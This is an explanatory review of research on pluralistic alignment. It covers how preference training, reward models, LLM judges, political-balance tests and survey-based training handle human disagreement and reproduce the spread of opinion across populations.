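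The researchers tested whether each model could pick out disputed pairs, using ROC AUC, on which guessing scores 0.5. The ordinary reward models scored between 0.40 and 0.49, slightly worse than guessing. The best distributional models scored 0.615 on MultiPref and 0.648 on HelpSteer2, about 0.16 higher than comparable ordinary models. These distributional models predicted which response people preferred about as well as ordinary models did.

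This is an improvement from a low base. At 0.648, the model ranks a disputed pair above an agreed one about 65% of the time, so a developer who used it to filter training data would miss many disputes and discard many pairs that people agreed about. Detecting a dispute doesn't determine how the chat model should handle it. The last stage of training still requires a single number for each response, and if the developer uses only the mean, the chat model will be as decisive as before.

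### Preferred or acceptable?

A comparison records which response someone liked better, but not whether the other one was also good. *Hidden Consensus* (Chua, Lee and colleagues, 2026) collected this information by showing Malaysian participants three AI responses to each of 107 requests on subjects such as religion, language and work, and asking whether each response was acceptable. Participants could accept all three or none. One of the paper's examples is the date of Malaysia's independence, which could be 1957, when Malaya became independent, or 1963, when Malaysia was formed.

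Three people judged each set of responses. For 85 of the 107 requests (79%), two or more responses each had the support of at least two judges. Chua and colleagues argue that choosing a single winner discards responses that a majority would accept.

The 79% figure shows that participants were fairly easy to satisfy, not that different communities supported different answers. Participants accepted 65% of all responses. If each judgement had been random and independent, with that same chance of "acceptable", about 80% of requests would still have had two or more majority-supported responses. When Chua and colleagues required all three judges to accept a response, the 79% figure fell to 21.5%. The study had only 20 participants, and Chua and colleagues present it as a demonstration of the problem, not as an estimate for Malaysia.

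People who would happily accept either of two responses can produce a lopsided vote when they have to choose. If everyone finds both acceptable but 80% slightly prefer one, ordinary training makes the other almost disappear from the model's answers. The reward model gets the same data as it would if 80% of people found that response offensive.

Comparisons also hide how strongly people feel. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys research that treats preference training as a kind of election. It notes that with one comparison per person, a public that doesn't care and a public split between two passionate camps both produce a 50/50 vote. Under certain conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to tell them apart.

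### When the majority loses

With two responses, preference training always favours the one that most people prefer, apart from the influence of the starting point, but with three or more it can favour a different one. Halpern and colleagues explain that an idealised Bradley–Terry reward model ranks responses by their Borda score, a measure from voting theory, which here is the chance that a random person prefers the response to a random alternative.

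Suppose six people rank three responses A, B, C, and four people rank them B, C, A. A beats both B and C by six votes to four, so its Borda score, the average share of votes it wins against the other responses, is 0.6. B loses to A but beats C unanimously, so its score is 0.7. If raters compare every pair equally often, the best-fitting reward for B is about 0.31 higher than for A. If the chat model starts out equally likely to give each response, training with $\beta = 0.1$ would make it give B about 95% of the time, although most people prefer A.

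Borda scoring tends to reward responses like B, which nobody ranks last. Halpern and colleagues mention the classic complaint that it favours bland options over distinctive ones that people either love or hate. The result can also depend on which responses happen to be sampled. C could be just a clumsier wording of B, but without C, A would beat B with 60% support and would appear 98% of the time. Adding a poor paraphrase of the minority's favourite is enough to reverse the outcome. This weakness is more serious here than in ordinary elections because language models constantly produce near-duplicates. One proposed fix gives less weight to responses that closely resemble others, but someone has to decide what counts as close.

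If the developer reduces each comparison to a majority label before training, the reward model instead ranks responses by how many head-to-head votes they win, and A comes first again. A choice that looks like routine data cleaning can therefore decide which group's preferred response ranks first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) warns that Borda-like averaging can frustrate a large group with strong preferences and smooth away rare but important ones.

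Abandoning the single reward doesn't necessarily help minorities. Nash learning from human feedback trains a model directly on head-to-head preferences, so that no rival model's responses would beat its own more than half the time. If majorities prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, the ideal model gives each of the three some of the time. But if one response beats every other, the ideal model without a penalty always gives that response, even if it wins each comparison by only 51% to 49%.

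Other proposals train several reward models. *Procedural Fairness Failures in RLHF from Preference Averaging* (Gopinadh, Kamuju and colleagues, 2026) simulated 60 raters in three equal groups, which preferred concise, detailed or technical responses. Using a separate reward model for each cluster of preferences, instead of a single model for everyone, reduced the accuracy gap between the best-served and worst-served groups from 15.9 to 9.6 percentage points. Because the groups were the same size, the experiment can't show how a small minority would fare. The single model is also a weak baseline, because it chose correctly between two responses only 46.9% of the time, which is worse than chance.

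Halpern and colleagues describe a method that fits a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed vote shares, without needing to sort people into groups. On a 60/40 question, reward models with 60% of the total weight favour one response and the rest favour the other. A developer can train a chat model on each reward model and pick one chat model at random for each request. Each chat model may still be extremely one-sided, but across many conversations the responses would appear in roughly the proportions in which people prefer them.

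## Why do chat models give both sides, and does that represent disagreement?

Choosing a chat model at random for each request would spread the public's views across conversations, but each user would still see only one of them. Chatbots more often put several views into a single response. Their developers ask for this, and preference training reinforces it when raters like balanced answers. Such a response shows that people disagree, but it may leave out how many people hold each view, and sometimes it includes almost nothing about the views themselves.

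### One question, three kinds of pluralism

*A Roadmap to Pluralistic Alignment* (Sorensen, Moore and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three ways for a model to represent people who disagree. Suppose 60% of a city's residents want to ban cars from the centre and 40% don't, and someone asks a chatbot whether the city should do it.

Under Overton pluralism, the chatbot presents every reasonable position in one response, such as the case for cleaner air and the concerns of people who can't walk far. Under steerable pluralism, the user asks for a particular perspective, perhaps a shopkeeper's, and the chatbot answers faithfully from it. Under distributional pluralism, the chatbot says "yes" in about 60 of every 100 conversations and "no" in the rest.

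These goals can conflict. A chatbot that always describes both sides never gives a plain "yes", so its answers can't match the 60/40 split. Sorensen and colleagues suggest the Overton kind for giving advice, the steerable kind for customisation and the distributional kind for simulating a population.

### Which answers are reasonable?

In political science, the Overton window is the range of ideas that the public considers acceptable at a given time. Sorensen and colleagues adapt the term to mean the set of all reasonable answers to a question. They call an answer reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if "significant swaths of the population" would agree with it. Developers may add their own restrictions, for example for safety. An ideal Overton-pluralistic model presents every answer in the window and no others.

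The two tests for reasonableness can give different results. A claim that nearly all specialists reject may still have a large following, which would make it reasonable under the second test. Sorensen and colleagues have a separate category for correct answers, which someone can verify conclusively or which almost everyone accepts, but their definitions don't settle what to do when a popular view contradicts a verified answer.

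Sorensen and colleagues suggest finding the window by surveying people, grouping similar answers, then polling people on which groups are reasonable and keeping those that reach a minimum level of support. A small survey can miss a view that one person in ten holds, and a minimum of 15% support would exclude it however many people took part. Expert annotators could decide instead, though Sorensen and colleagues note this may be difficult to scale.

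### From "yes" or "no" to "both"

Lake, Choi and Durrett (2024), in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism*, found that Llama 2 Chat gave both sides of controversial questions much more often than the base version of Llama 2, which usually took one side. The base model had learned only to continue text, while Meta had trained the chat model further on example conversations and human preferences. The researchers asked each model 434 questions, five times each, and had GPT-4 label every response "yes", "no", "both" or "other".

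The chat model's five responses to a question were also more alike, though each response included more viewpoints. An evaluator who only compared the responses with each other would therefore see a loss of viewpoints. For example, if a model answers "yes" three times and "no" twice, the entropy of its labels is 0.97 bits, but if it answers "both" five times, the entropy is zero.

Lake and colleagues also checked whether the chat model had lost useful content. On 50 open-ended questions, they had GPT-4 rate how helpful each base response was and how much of it the chat response covered. The base responses that were covered least were mostly unhelpful. They conclude that chat training filters and combines what the base model would say over several attempts. Putting a few example answers in the base model's prompt, without further training, also made its stances more consistent.

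Length probably explains part of the shift. The chat model's responses to the controversial questions were eleven times as long as the base model's, and two arguments are hard to fit into a couple of sentences. The label "both" also covers vague accounts of two positions as well as careful ones. A shift from "no" to "both" is not always an improvement, since one of the questions is whether there were dinosaurs on Noah's Ark.

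*Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?* (2026) tested models by having them reason about clinical cases and then choose between two recommendations. Their responses averaged 0.86 out of 1 on a score for mentioning the values that favoured each choice. They averaged only 0.61 on a similar score for how much of the response discussed each side's values, which suggests that models gave more space to the side they went on to choose. Their recommendations were still highly consistent, so a model can evidently discuss both sides without its decisions varying much.

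### What LLM judges reward

Reward models often favour one response as strongly on disputed pairs as on agreed ones, and Zhang and colleagues found much the same in LLM judges. They gave a judge pairs of responses from the same two datasets, using the instructions from a popular chatbot benchmark, and recorded how often it named a winner instead of a tie:

| Human preferences | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
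|---|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 73.1% | 64.6% |
| Mostly called it a tie | 42.6% | 51.9% |
| Disagreed | 73.8% | 57.3% |
| Disagreed, with strong preferences both ways | 76.0% | 65.0% |

Zhang and colleagues think an ideal judge would call disputed pairs ties. On HelpSteer2, the actual judge called ties slightly more often on disputed pairs than on agreed ones, but not when people felt strongly. A judge that names a winner may still have correctly predicted the majority, but a benchmark that records only the win doesn't show how close the vote was.

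When human raters disagreed about whether a model should have refused a request, the judge preferred the response that complied 68% of the time and the other response 18% of the time. On unclear requests, it gave an average score of 8.48 out of 10 to responses that covered several possible meanings and 6.94 to those that asked the user to clarify. Training a model on these scores would teach it to answer several versions of a question instead of asking which one the user meant.

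Zhang and colleagues call the first kind an "overton" response, but a response can cover several meanings of a question without covering several positions on it. Someone who asks how to get to Cambridge may mean the English city or the American one, and nobody disputes where either is. The result shows that judges favor broad responses, but only suggests that they would also favor them on contested questions.

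The researchers then used one of their distributional reward models to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark of real user requests. Twenty-one of these involved disputes about whether to refuse, and the benchmark's judge preferred the complying response every time. In six cases, a model asked for clarification of an unclear request, and it lost five of them. Zhang and colleagues recommend removing divisive prompts from general benchmarks. This would make the scores fairer, but, like dropping the unsettled items from the MSCEIT 2, it would prevent the benchmark from testing how models handle disagreement.

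### Measuring coverage

A direct test of Overton pluralism compares the positions in a response with the positions that people hold. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that this takes two measures. If $H$ is the set of positions that people support and $M$ is the set in the response, then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|H|}, \qquad \text{validity} = \frac{|M \cap H|}{|M|}$$

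Suppose people hold five positions, and a response presents four, three of which match theirs. Its coverage is 60% and its validity is 75%. A response that listed twenty positions, including all five, would have perfect coverage but only 25% validity, so a developer who measured coverage alone would prefer the long list. Neither measure accounts for how many people hold each position, so leaving out a view that half the public holds lowers coverage as much as leaving out one held by 5%.

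Benchmarks differ in how they identify what people think. According to *Where Models Converge and Humans Diverge* (2026), OvertonBench bases its coverage score on human judgements, while PluralEval starts from real discussions. PluralEval breaks the discussions into single opinions, groups similar ones, and uses a language model to check which groups of opinions a response expresses.

Coverage also depends on whether it is measured by single topics or whole perspectives. *Evaluating Pluralism in LLMs through Latent Perspectives* (2026) tested how many of the topics in human book reviews appeared at least once in reviews by language models. Gemini 2.5, writing as a range of personas, covered 98% of the topics, while GPT-4 covered 63%. Coverage was considerably lower for perspectives, meaning the combinations of points that people make in a review. A model can therefore mention nearly every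 topic that readers raise about a book and still miss some of their perspectives.

*Narrowing the Horizon* (2026) criticizes earlier work on Overton pluralism because a coverage score doesn't identify which views are missing. A model with 90% coverage might omit a different view each time, or it might always omit the same one. *POW* (2025) comes closer to identifying the missing views by mapping which political positions a model will argue for at all. Most of the models it studied had left-liberal defaults and wouldn't, or couldn't, argue for authoritarian positions of the left or right, or for positions that were both economically right-wing and liberal. Meta's Llama 4 covered up to half of the map, an improvement on Llama 2.

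Covering many views is different from sounding neutral. *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) cites OvertonBench's developers, who found a moderate tendency for models that sounded more politically neutral to represent fewer people's views.

### Training a model to cover more views

Developers can also train models directly to cover a range of perspectives. Fu, Son and Bogunovic (2026) did this with small open models in *Overton Pluralistic Reinforcement Learning for Large Language Models*. They started from ValuePrism, a dataset of social situations with several perspectives on each, removed near-duplicates, and ensured that every situation had at least five distinct perspectives. They first trained the models to write a list of perspectives followed by a readable summary, then trained them further with reinforcement learning.

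In outline, the reward for a response is

$$R = a\,\frac{\text{reference perspectives matched}}{\text{all reference perspectives}} + b\,\frac{\text{distinct perspectives listed}}{\text{all perspectives listed}} + \text{format}$$

Coverage is worth up to 1.5 points, distinctness up to 0.3 and correct formatting up to 0.2. A second model finds matches by measuring how similar two perspectives are in meaning. A pair counts only if the two are similar enough and each is the other's closest match. Each perspective can be matched only once, so one vague sentence can't earn credit for several perspectives. Without this one-to-one rule, a trained model's score on situations with five perspectives fell from 54.6 to 39.4.

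Fu and colleagues tested the models on held-out situations from their own dataset, scoring from 0 to 100 how strongly responses expressed the reference perspectives. They also used an adjusted version of OvertonBench, with scores from 0 to 1.

| System | Own dataset | Adjusted OvertonBench |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, asked for several perspectives | 27.3 | 0.337 |
| Qwen3-8B after Overton training | 47.2 | 0.428 |
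| GPT-OSS-20B, asked for several perspectives | 34.0 | 0.421 |
| GPT-5.4, asked for several perspectives | 39.2 | 0.441 |
| Several community models plus a summariser | 39.2 | 0.389 |

The trained model did better than GPT-5.4 on data like its training data but slightly worse on the outside benchmark, so some of its lead on the first test probably comes from familiarity with the dataset's style. It still did substantially better than the untrained model on both, and it didn't need to be asked for several perspectives.

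The distinctness reward also made response length level off during training. Without it, responses kept getting longer as the model padded its list to catch more matches. Giving distinctness the same weight as coverage lowered the coverage score from 54.6 to 43.7 and raised distinctness by only about one point.

The reward still encourages coverage but not validity. It doesn't penalize a perspective that matches nothing in the reference set, provided it differs from the others on the list. It would also give a perspective with 2% support as much credit as one with 60%, and the training data couldn't correct this because it doesn't record support. Fu and colleagues describe the references as human perspectives, but they also explain that an OpenAI model wrote them and people then checked them. The trained models therefore learned to cover something closer to one language model's idea of human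 disagreement than to a survey of it.

### How Anthropic and OpenAI test for political balance

On political topics, chat models give both sides partly because companies tell them to. According to Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), Claude should try to represent multiple perspectives where there is no empirical or moral consensus, and should avoid volunteering political opinions. Anthropic gives Claude such instructions at the start of every conversation on its website and rewards related character traits in training.

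To test the result, Anthropic sends a model pairs of requests on the same topic from opposing political sides. Its 2025 test had 1,350 pairs on 150 topics, mostly from US politics, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded the responses on three measures:

- Even-handedness compares the two responses. Three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.
- Opposing perspectives records whether a response acknowledges the other side, including through caveats with words such as "however" and "although".
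- Refusals records whether the model declined to help.

Hedging helps a model on the second measure. It should make little difference to even-handedness if both responses hedge equally, and it counts against the model if it becomes a refusal.

Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95% for even-handedness, compared with 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4. But Opus acknowledged opposing views in only 46% of its responses, the highest figure of the six models. A high even-handedness score therefore mostly means that a model helps both sides equally, even if it doesn't present both in every response. This is sensible because many requests asked for a persuasive essay or an argument, and a user who wants the best case for one side may not want it full of caveats. The comparison between companies is rougher because Claude had its usual instructions, while GPT-5 and Gemini had none.

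Graders can disagree about whether empty balance counts as even-handed. When Anthropic repeated part of the test with GPT-5 as the grader, GPT-5's grades for even-handedness agreed with Claude's 92% of the time. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some of the exceptions, including responses that only acknowledged that an issue was complex and that people saw it differently. Claude marked those pairs as lacking even-handedness, while GPT-5 was more lenient. The scores above are for 2025 models. Anthropic still tests for political even-handedness, and its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 has a section on it.

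OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes about 500 prompts on 100 topics. Each topic has five versions, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. A GPT-5 grader scores each response individually for bias, from 0 (best) to 1. It checks for five faults: dismissing the user's view, amplifying the user's slant, stating political opinions as the model's own, covering legitimate viewpoints unequally, and refusing without a good reason.

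OpenAI reported that its GPT-5 models had bias scores about 30% lower than their predecessors'. When bias appeared, it was usually personal opinion, unequal coverage or amplified slant. Strongly worded liberal prompts had the largest effect.

These rules give no credit for hedging itself, but they penalise a response that leaves out a legitimate side unless the user asked for only one. Describing both sides is therefore usually safest. A response that said only "people disagree, and it depends on your values" might also score well because it expresses no opinion and favours nobody, but that would depend on whether the grader treated it as a refusal.

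### Evasive balance and false balance

A chat model could answer the question about banning cars by saying that the issue is complex and there are good arguments on both sides, but that answer would fit almost any question. It could instead say that 60% of residents in a recent survey supported a ban, mainly people who live in the centre and want less noise, while 40% opposed it, many of them shopkeepers worried about deliveries. This second answer gives the positions, how many people hold each one, who they are and why they hold it.

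Under Lake and colleagues' labels, each answer would probably count as "both". Their coverage scores would differ because the first states no position, but the second would get no credit for its percentages. None of the benchmarks or company tests described here clearly rewards a model for reporting how many people hold each view.

Some training methods treat hedging as a fault. *ClaimDiff-RL* (2026), a method for training models to describe images, counts a hedge as an error when the picture supports a definite claim, and lowers the reward for a caption with too many phrases such as "possibly" or "A or B". This makes sense for counting chairs in a photograph, but on a contested question it would discourage a model from accurately reporting a dispute.

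Even a detailed answer can mislead if it gives equal space to positions with unequal support. If 97% of specialists accept a claim and 3% reject it, giving each side a paragraph of the same length suggests an even split. This problem, known as false balance or bothsidesism, is the main objection to Overton pluralism.

Anthropic's test could encourage false balance, because it checks for similarly strong evidence in both responses when measuring even-handedness. When the evidence clearly favours one side, an accurate model can't meet that standard. Anthropic separately asks Claude to be factually accurate, and OpenAI applies its coverage rule only where several legitimate viewpoints exist. Both companies still have to decide which disputes are open, which is the same problem the Overton window raises.

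A stricter window can avoid false balance by leaving out the 3%. That seems right for a factual claim that the evidence has settled. But for questions of value, the same rule would exclude the views of small communities, even on matters that mostly affect them.

A model could also give each position space in proportion to its support. In a 400-word answer, a 3% minority would get 12 words, barely enough to state a reason. But a moral position isn't weaker because fewer people hold it, and an unfamiliar one may take longer to explain.

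Sorensen and colleagues suggest stating the support or certainty for each answer, although they note that the language models of the time struggled to do this. It is the most promising of the three remedies because it lets a model explain a minority view properly without making it look popular. The model would need to specify whose support it is reporting, since specialists and the public may divide quite differently. It would also need real figures. Nobody has run a survey on many questions, and in those cases an honest answer would give the split as unknown instead of supplying a plausible percentage.

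## Can a model reproduce the spread of opinion in a population?

A model might be able to estimate how opinion splits on a question that nobody has surveyed. Researchers test such estimates on questions that people have already answered. They leave the results out of the prompt and compare the model's distribution with the real one.

The target has to specify a question $x$, a population $g$ and a distance $D$. If $P_H(y \mid x, g)$ is the share of that population who give answer $y$, and $P_M$ is the model's distribution, the aim is to make

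$$D\big(P_M(y \mid x, g),\ P_H(y \mid x, g)\big)$$

as small as possible. This is the goal of distributional pluralism. The share of people who would ban cars from city centres is one number for Londoners and another for Texans, so a claim that a model "matches public opinion" means little until someone names the public.

The score also depends on which distance is used. Suppose a model wrongly moves 20% of people from "very likely" to "somewhat likely" on a four-point scale. The total variation distance is 0.2, and it would still be 0.2 if the model had moved them to "very unlikely". The Wasserstein distance would be three times as large for the longer move. Some papers report the Jensen–Shannon divergence and others its square root, so a score of 0.09 in one paper can be the same result as 0.30 in another.

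Most of the targets come from two collections of survey questions, OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA. Santurkar and colleagues built OpinionQA for their study of whose opinions models reflect. It uses the American Trends Panel, a group of US adults whom Pew surveys regularly. GlobalOpinionQA covers many countries, with questions from the World Values Survey and Pew's Global Attitudes Survey.

### Three ways to read a model's distribution

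An evaluator can look up the probability the model gives each answer letter as its next token. They can also collect many answers and count them, or ask the model to state the shares in text, such as "A 25%, B 20%, C 45%, D 10%".

Different ways of measuring a model's output distribution can give very different results for the same model. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024) showed this with a biased coin in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*. They told a model the chance of heads and asked it to simulate a flip. Its next-token probabilities were far from the number in the prompt. When the model wrote out 30 flips in a row, or stated the chance of heads, it came much closer.

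When a model gives a single answer, its next-token probabilities determine how likely each option is. When it writes a sequence of 30 answers, each letter depends on the ones before it, so the model can switch to tails after a run of heads. Stating each answer's share involves no random choice. If the model replies with a single letter, asking the same question in many separate conversations doesn't help, because the counts only estimate its next-token probabilities.

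Meister and colleagues then asked models to answer as members of a particular group, using OpinionQA, GlobalOpinionQA and a new set of questions about which books people would read. The table gives the average total variation distance from the group's real answers:

| How the evaluator read the distribution | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares stated in words | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |
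| Sequence of 30 answers | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Answer probabilities, after temperature scaling | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |
| Answer probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |

Giving every option an equal share would have scored 0.363, which is better than the raw answer probabilities did. Some of the error in the sequences is unavoidable, since 30 random draws from the true shares would be off by 0.115 on average. These models are now old, but *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (2025) uses stated shares because of the result.

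A chatbot that correctly reports a 60/40 split in opinion may still answer "yes" in 99 of 100 conversations. It can describe the spread without reproducing it, but distributional pluralism in the strict sense requires the answers themselves to vary. Someone who needs simulated respondents can instead ask the model for the shares and use an ordinary random number generator to draw answers in those proportions.

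Even the best readings were not very accurate. On OpinionQA and the book questions, GPT-4's stated shares were off by 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed how a group had answered. Meister and colleagues point out that nobody would base social science on people's guesses about what others think.

### What chat training does to the spread

Preference training should in theory sharpen a model's answers, and measurements of real models agree. Sorensen, Newman and colleagues (2025), in *Spectrum Tuning*, compared base models with the chat versions that their developers had released. They also tested their own method, which starts from the base model. These are the Jensen–Shannon divergences on GlobalOpinionQA:

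| Model | Base | Chat | Spectrum Tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.094 | 0.270 | 0.077 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.088 | 0.274 | 0.090 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.108 | 0.163 | 0.091 |

Across these three models and seven datasets, the chat version was further from the target in 20 of 21 comparisons. The exception was a task about random draws from an urn. But the researchers read the answer probabilities, the method under which Meister and colleagues' chat models scored worst. The results therefore show that chat models' answers are too concentrated, but not how well the same models could have described the split.

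Spectrum Tuning trains a model on data from over 40 sources, including individual people's survey answers, ratings and random numbers. Each training example is a task description followed by many outputs in random order, and only the outputs count towards the loss. For the first output, the model has only the description, so it does best by spreading its probability over everything that might follow. For later outputs, it can also use the earlier ones to infer whose answers or which distribution it is predicting.

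The tuned models' divergence averaged 0.069 over the seven datasets, none of which they had trained on, compared with 0.083 for base models and 0.228 for chat models. The gain over base models looks small partly because the score ignores any probability a model gives to invalid answers. Base models put only about half their probability on valid answers, while the tuned models put over 90% on them. The tuned models generally do worse than chat models on ordinary tests and about as well as the base models they came from.

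### Training on survey results

A developer can also train a model directly on published surveys. For *Language Model Fine-Tuning on Scaled Survey Data*, Suh, Jahanparast and colleagues (2025) built a dataset called SubPOP. Its training set has 3,229 questions from the American Trends Panel, with answers from 22 groups of Americans. It excludes the surveys used in OpinionQA. They put each group's description in the prompt and trained the model to minimise the forward KL divergence between the group's answer distribution and the model's.

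Training cut Llama 3 70B's average Wasserstein distance on OpinionQA from 0.138 to 0.094. Giving every answer an equal share would score 0.178, and a resample of the real respondents scores 0.031, which is about the best any model could do. Training closed roughly 40% of the gap between the original model and that resample. The distance also fell from 0.160 to 0.096 on the General Social Survey, which a different organisation runs. Much smaller models did nearly as well after training, including one that had started barely better than equal shares.

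A method can get the top answer right more often and still match the spread of opinion poorly. In the same comparison, a rival method called Modular Pluralism, which combines models trained on text from different communities, reduced the share of questions with the wrong top answer from 73% to 56%. But its distance from the human shares was 0.285, far greater than if it had given every answer an equal share.

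More data would improve the results slowly. Training on a quarter of SubPOP gave about three quarters of the improvement from the full dataset. Suh and colleagues estimate that 25 times as much data would bring Mistral 7B to a distance of 0.07, still more than twice the distance for resampled people.

### Does the training carry over?

In *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, Jo (2026) examined how this kind of training affects a model beyond the questions it covers. Jo trained a one-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.2, very small by current standards, on 70% of OpinionQA's 1,506 questions and held back some of the rest for testing. The training used soft cross-entropy, which rewards the model for matching the true share of respondents who chose each answer.

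| Method | Average Wasserstein distance |
|---|---|
| No training | 0.22 |
| One temperature for all questions | 0.17 |
| Best temperature for each question | 0.11 |
| After training, on the training questions | 0.12 |
| After training, on unseen questions | 0.13 |

Choosing the best temperature for each question requires the survey result, so it can't be done in practice, but it shows how far a model could get by adjusting only its confidence. A single temperature for all questions achieved 0.05 of the 0.09 improvement on unseen questions, so over half of the gain might come from making an overconfident model less sure of everything. The rest probably reflects something about the questions, since training, unlike temperature, can change how the model ranks the answers.

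Jo then collected more Pew surveys, sorted them into eight topics, and trained the model on one topic at a time. Training on almost any topic reduced the distance on almost every other. The distance fell most on trust in institutions after training on COVID-19 or politics, and on the culture around technology, such as online dating, after training on questions about AI and large technology companies.

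Jo attributes the gains to opinions on these topics being related, which is plausible for the largest gains but explains less well why nearly everything improved. The comparison was with the untrained model, so some of the improvement on distant topics may again come from lower confidence. Comparing the results with a temperature-scaled model would help separate the effect of lower confidence from that of related opinions.

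The other experiment used *Family Feud*, a game show in which contestants guess how 100 people answered a question. When asked to name something people read besides books, 49 of the 100 said magazines, 43 said newspapers and 4 said road signs. The task is harder than multiple choice because the model has to produce the answers as well as their shares. Training on a tenth of the 8,714 questions lowered the total variation distance on unseen ones from about 0.74 to 0.67. The share of questions on which none of the model's answers matched a human one fell from about 30% to 20%.

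After this training, the model lost some of its creative ability. It left about one in three short stories unfinished, and its jokes stopped before the punchline. For example, it would write "Why did the scarecrow win an award?" without giving the answer. The model probably learned to stop early because the training answers were a few words long and ended with a stop marker. However, its jokes were more varied than before.

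The effects on general knowledge were inconsistent. Training on OpinionQA changed the model's free text little but lowered its scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic subjects, while training on *Family Feud* raised those scores. Jo concludes that the side effects are unpredictable, though results from one very small model are weak evidence about larger ones.

### Estimating opinion without opinion data

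Training a model on survey data requires surveys, which many countries and topics lack. Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) try to predict opinion without them in *Demographic Pluralism*. Given a question and a country, their system chooses relevant characteristics, always including age and gender and sometimes adding education, religion or ethnicity. It uses public population statistics to list the possible groups, and a language model removes implausible ones. A model then writes several different perspectives for each group, predicts an answer distribution for each perspective, and averages the results.

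The method was tested on 28,763 question-country pairs from GlobalOpinionQA. With four open models, the average Jensen–Shannon distance was between 0.27 and 0.29. Simply asking the same models to answer for the country gave distances between 0.32 and 0.42.

Part of this advantage may come from the averaging alone. Wu and colleagues read answer probabilities at a temperature of 0.1, which would turn a model's 60/40 split into about 98/2. If they used the same setting for the simple prompt, its estimates were bound to look overconfident, while averaging many one-sided answers recovers some of the spread. A simple prompt at a higher temperature would be a fairer comparison. The demographic details do seem to help, since removing them while keeping several perspectives usually made the estimates worse.

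The system also beat a method that fine-tunes on real survey answers on three of the four models. But on one of those three, the fine-tuning had apparently gone wrong, because the fine-tuned model scored 0.539 and the same model with a simple prompt scored 0.394 (lower is better). On the fourth model, where fine-tuning worked best, it scored 0.217 and the system scored 0.292.

Counting every group equally gave slightly better estimates than weighting groups by size, because the model's errors tended to be larger for the bigger groups. That makes the result harder to interpret as a scaled-down version of the population.

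### A perfect total with every group wrong

An accurate total can hide large errors. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models*, a survey of 70 works from October 2026, gives an invented example with two groups of equal size:

| Group | People who favour A | Model's share for A | Total variation distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| First half of the population | 80% | 20% | 0.6 |
| Second half | 20% | 80% | 0.6 |
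| Everyone | 50% | 50% | 0 |

The model attributes each group's opinions to the other, but the errors cancel, so a benchmark that checked only the total would give it a perfect score. This is worse than failing to distinguish the groups, because a campaign that used the model to decide which group to address would choose the wrong one.

Averaging the distance over groups detects the reversal, but it can still miss a model that makes groups too similar. *Cultural Divergence Preservation* (2026) took real answers to the World Values Survey and replaced each country's answers with the average across countries. This removed all differences between countries, yet the resulting Jensen–Shannon divergence from the real answers was only 9.3% of a typical language model's. Models' other errors are so large that losing every national difference would barely change their score.

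Wu and colleagues checked whether their method's errors were cancelling out by using survey records to work out real answers for 79% of their demographic groups. Writing several perspectives per group instead of one reduced the average distance from those answers from 0.38 to 0.27. The improvement for whole countries was about as large, so it didn't come only from errors cancelling out.

### Getting each group right

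One way to test this is through steerable pluralism, in which a model takes up a perspective on request. The evaluator names a group in the prompt and compares the model's answers with the group's real ones. *Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* suggests measuring the distance between the two with and without the instruction, then subtracting the distance with it from the distance without it. A positive result means that the instruction brought the model closer to the group, whereas a change in the model's answers alone could be a move towards a stereotype. The test should include questions on which groups agree, since a model that invents differences will do badly on them.

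Training a model on surveys helps it reproduce the spread of opinion. People with similar levels of education tend to agree more than people with very different levels. Suh and colleagues found no such pattern when they prompted Llama 2 with different education levels before training it on surveys. After training, the pattern appeared, even for four education groups that weren't in the training data.

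Prompts alone often produce stereotypes. When Meister and colleagues told models to answer as Democrats, 13% of the simulated readers said they were very unlikely to read a given book, compared with 33% of real Democrats. Showing the models five similar questions with the group's real answers greatly reduced the error.

Wang, Shan and Ku (2026) ran a more detailed test in *Necessary for What?* They gave eleven open models eight of a real person's survey answers, with or without that person's demographic profile, and asked them to predict the person's answers to other questions. On a Pew survey about economic inequality, people's answers showed 1,281 clear differences of at least five percentage points between groups. The median model reproduced 23% of them without the profile and 42% with it. A simple statistical model trained on other people's answers to the same questions reproduced about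 82%.

The models reproduced 76% of the differences in circumstances, such as savings and debts, but 22% of those in attitudes. For example, Catholics were 34 points more likely than atheists to say that the federal government isn't responsible for providing adequate retirement income, but seven of the eleven models had atheists as more likely to say so.

Wang and colleagues tested where the group differences came from by pairing each person's earlier answers with someone else's profile. Among the real respondents, people with high incomes were 45 percentage points more likely than people with lower incomes to hold investments outside retirement accounts. In the median model, a high-income label produced a 51-point difference, while the person's actual income made a 2-point difference. A simulated panel could therefore reproduce well-known group differences, a common check on such panels,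 by relying mostly on labels and using little of what its members had said.

*When Synthetic Users Fail* (2026) reports that people's political views explain about 10% of the variation in attitudes to gender roles in the General Social Survey, but 60–69% in simulated answers. This looks like the opposite of the problem Wang and colleagues found, which was that differences between groups were typically only a fifth of their real size.

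Both findings can be true because they measure different things. Suppose every simulated liberal answers 3.1 on a five-point scale and every simulated conservative answers 2.9. The groups differ by only 0.2 points, but politics explains all the variation because everyone within a group gives the same answer. The studies also used different questions and prompts, so this may not be the full explanation. In either case, the models leave out much of the disagreement within groups.

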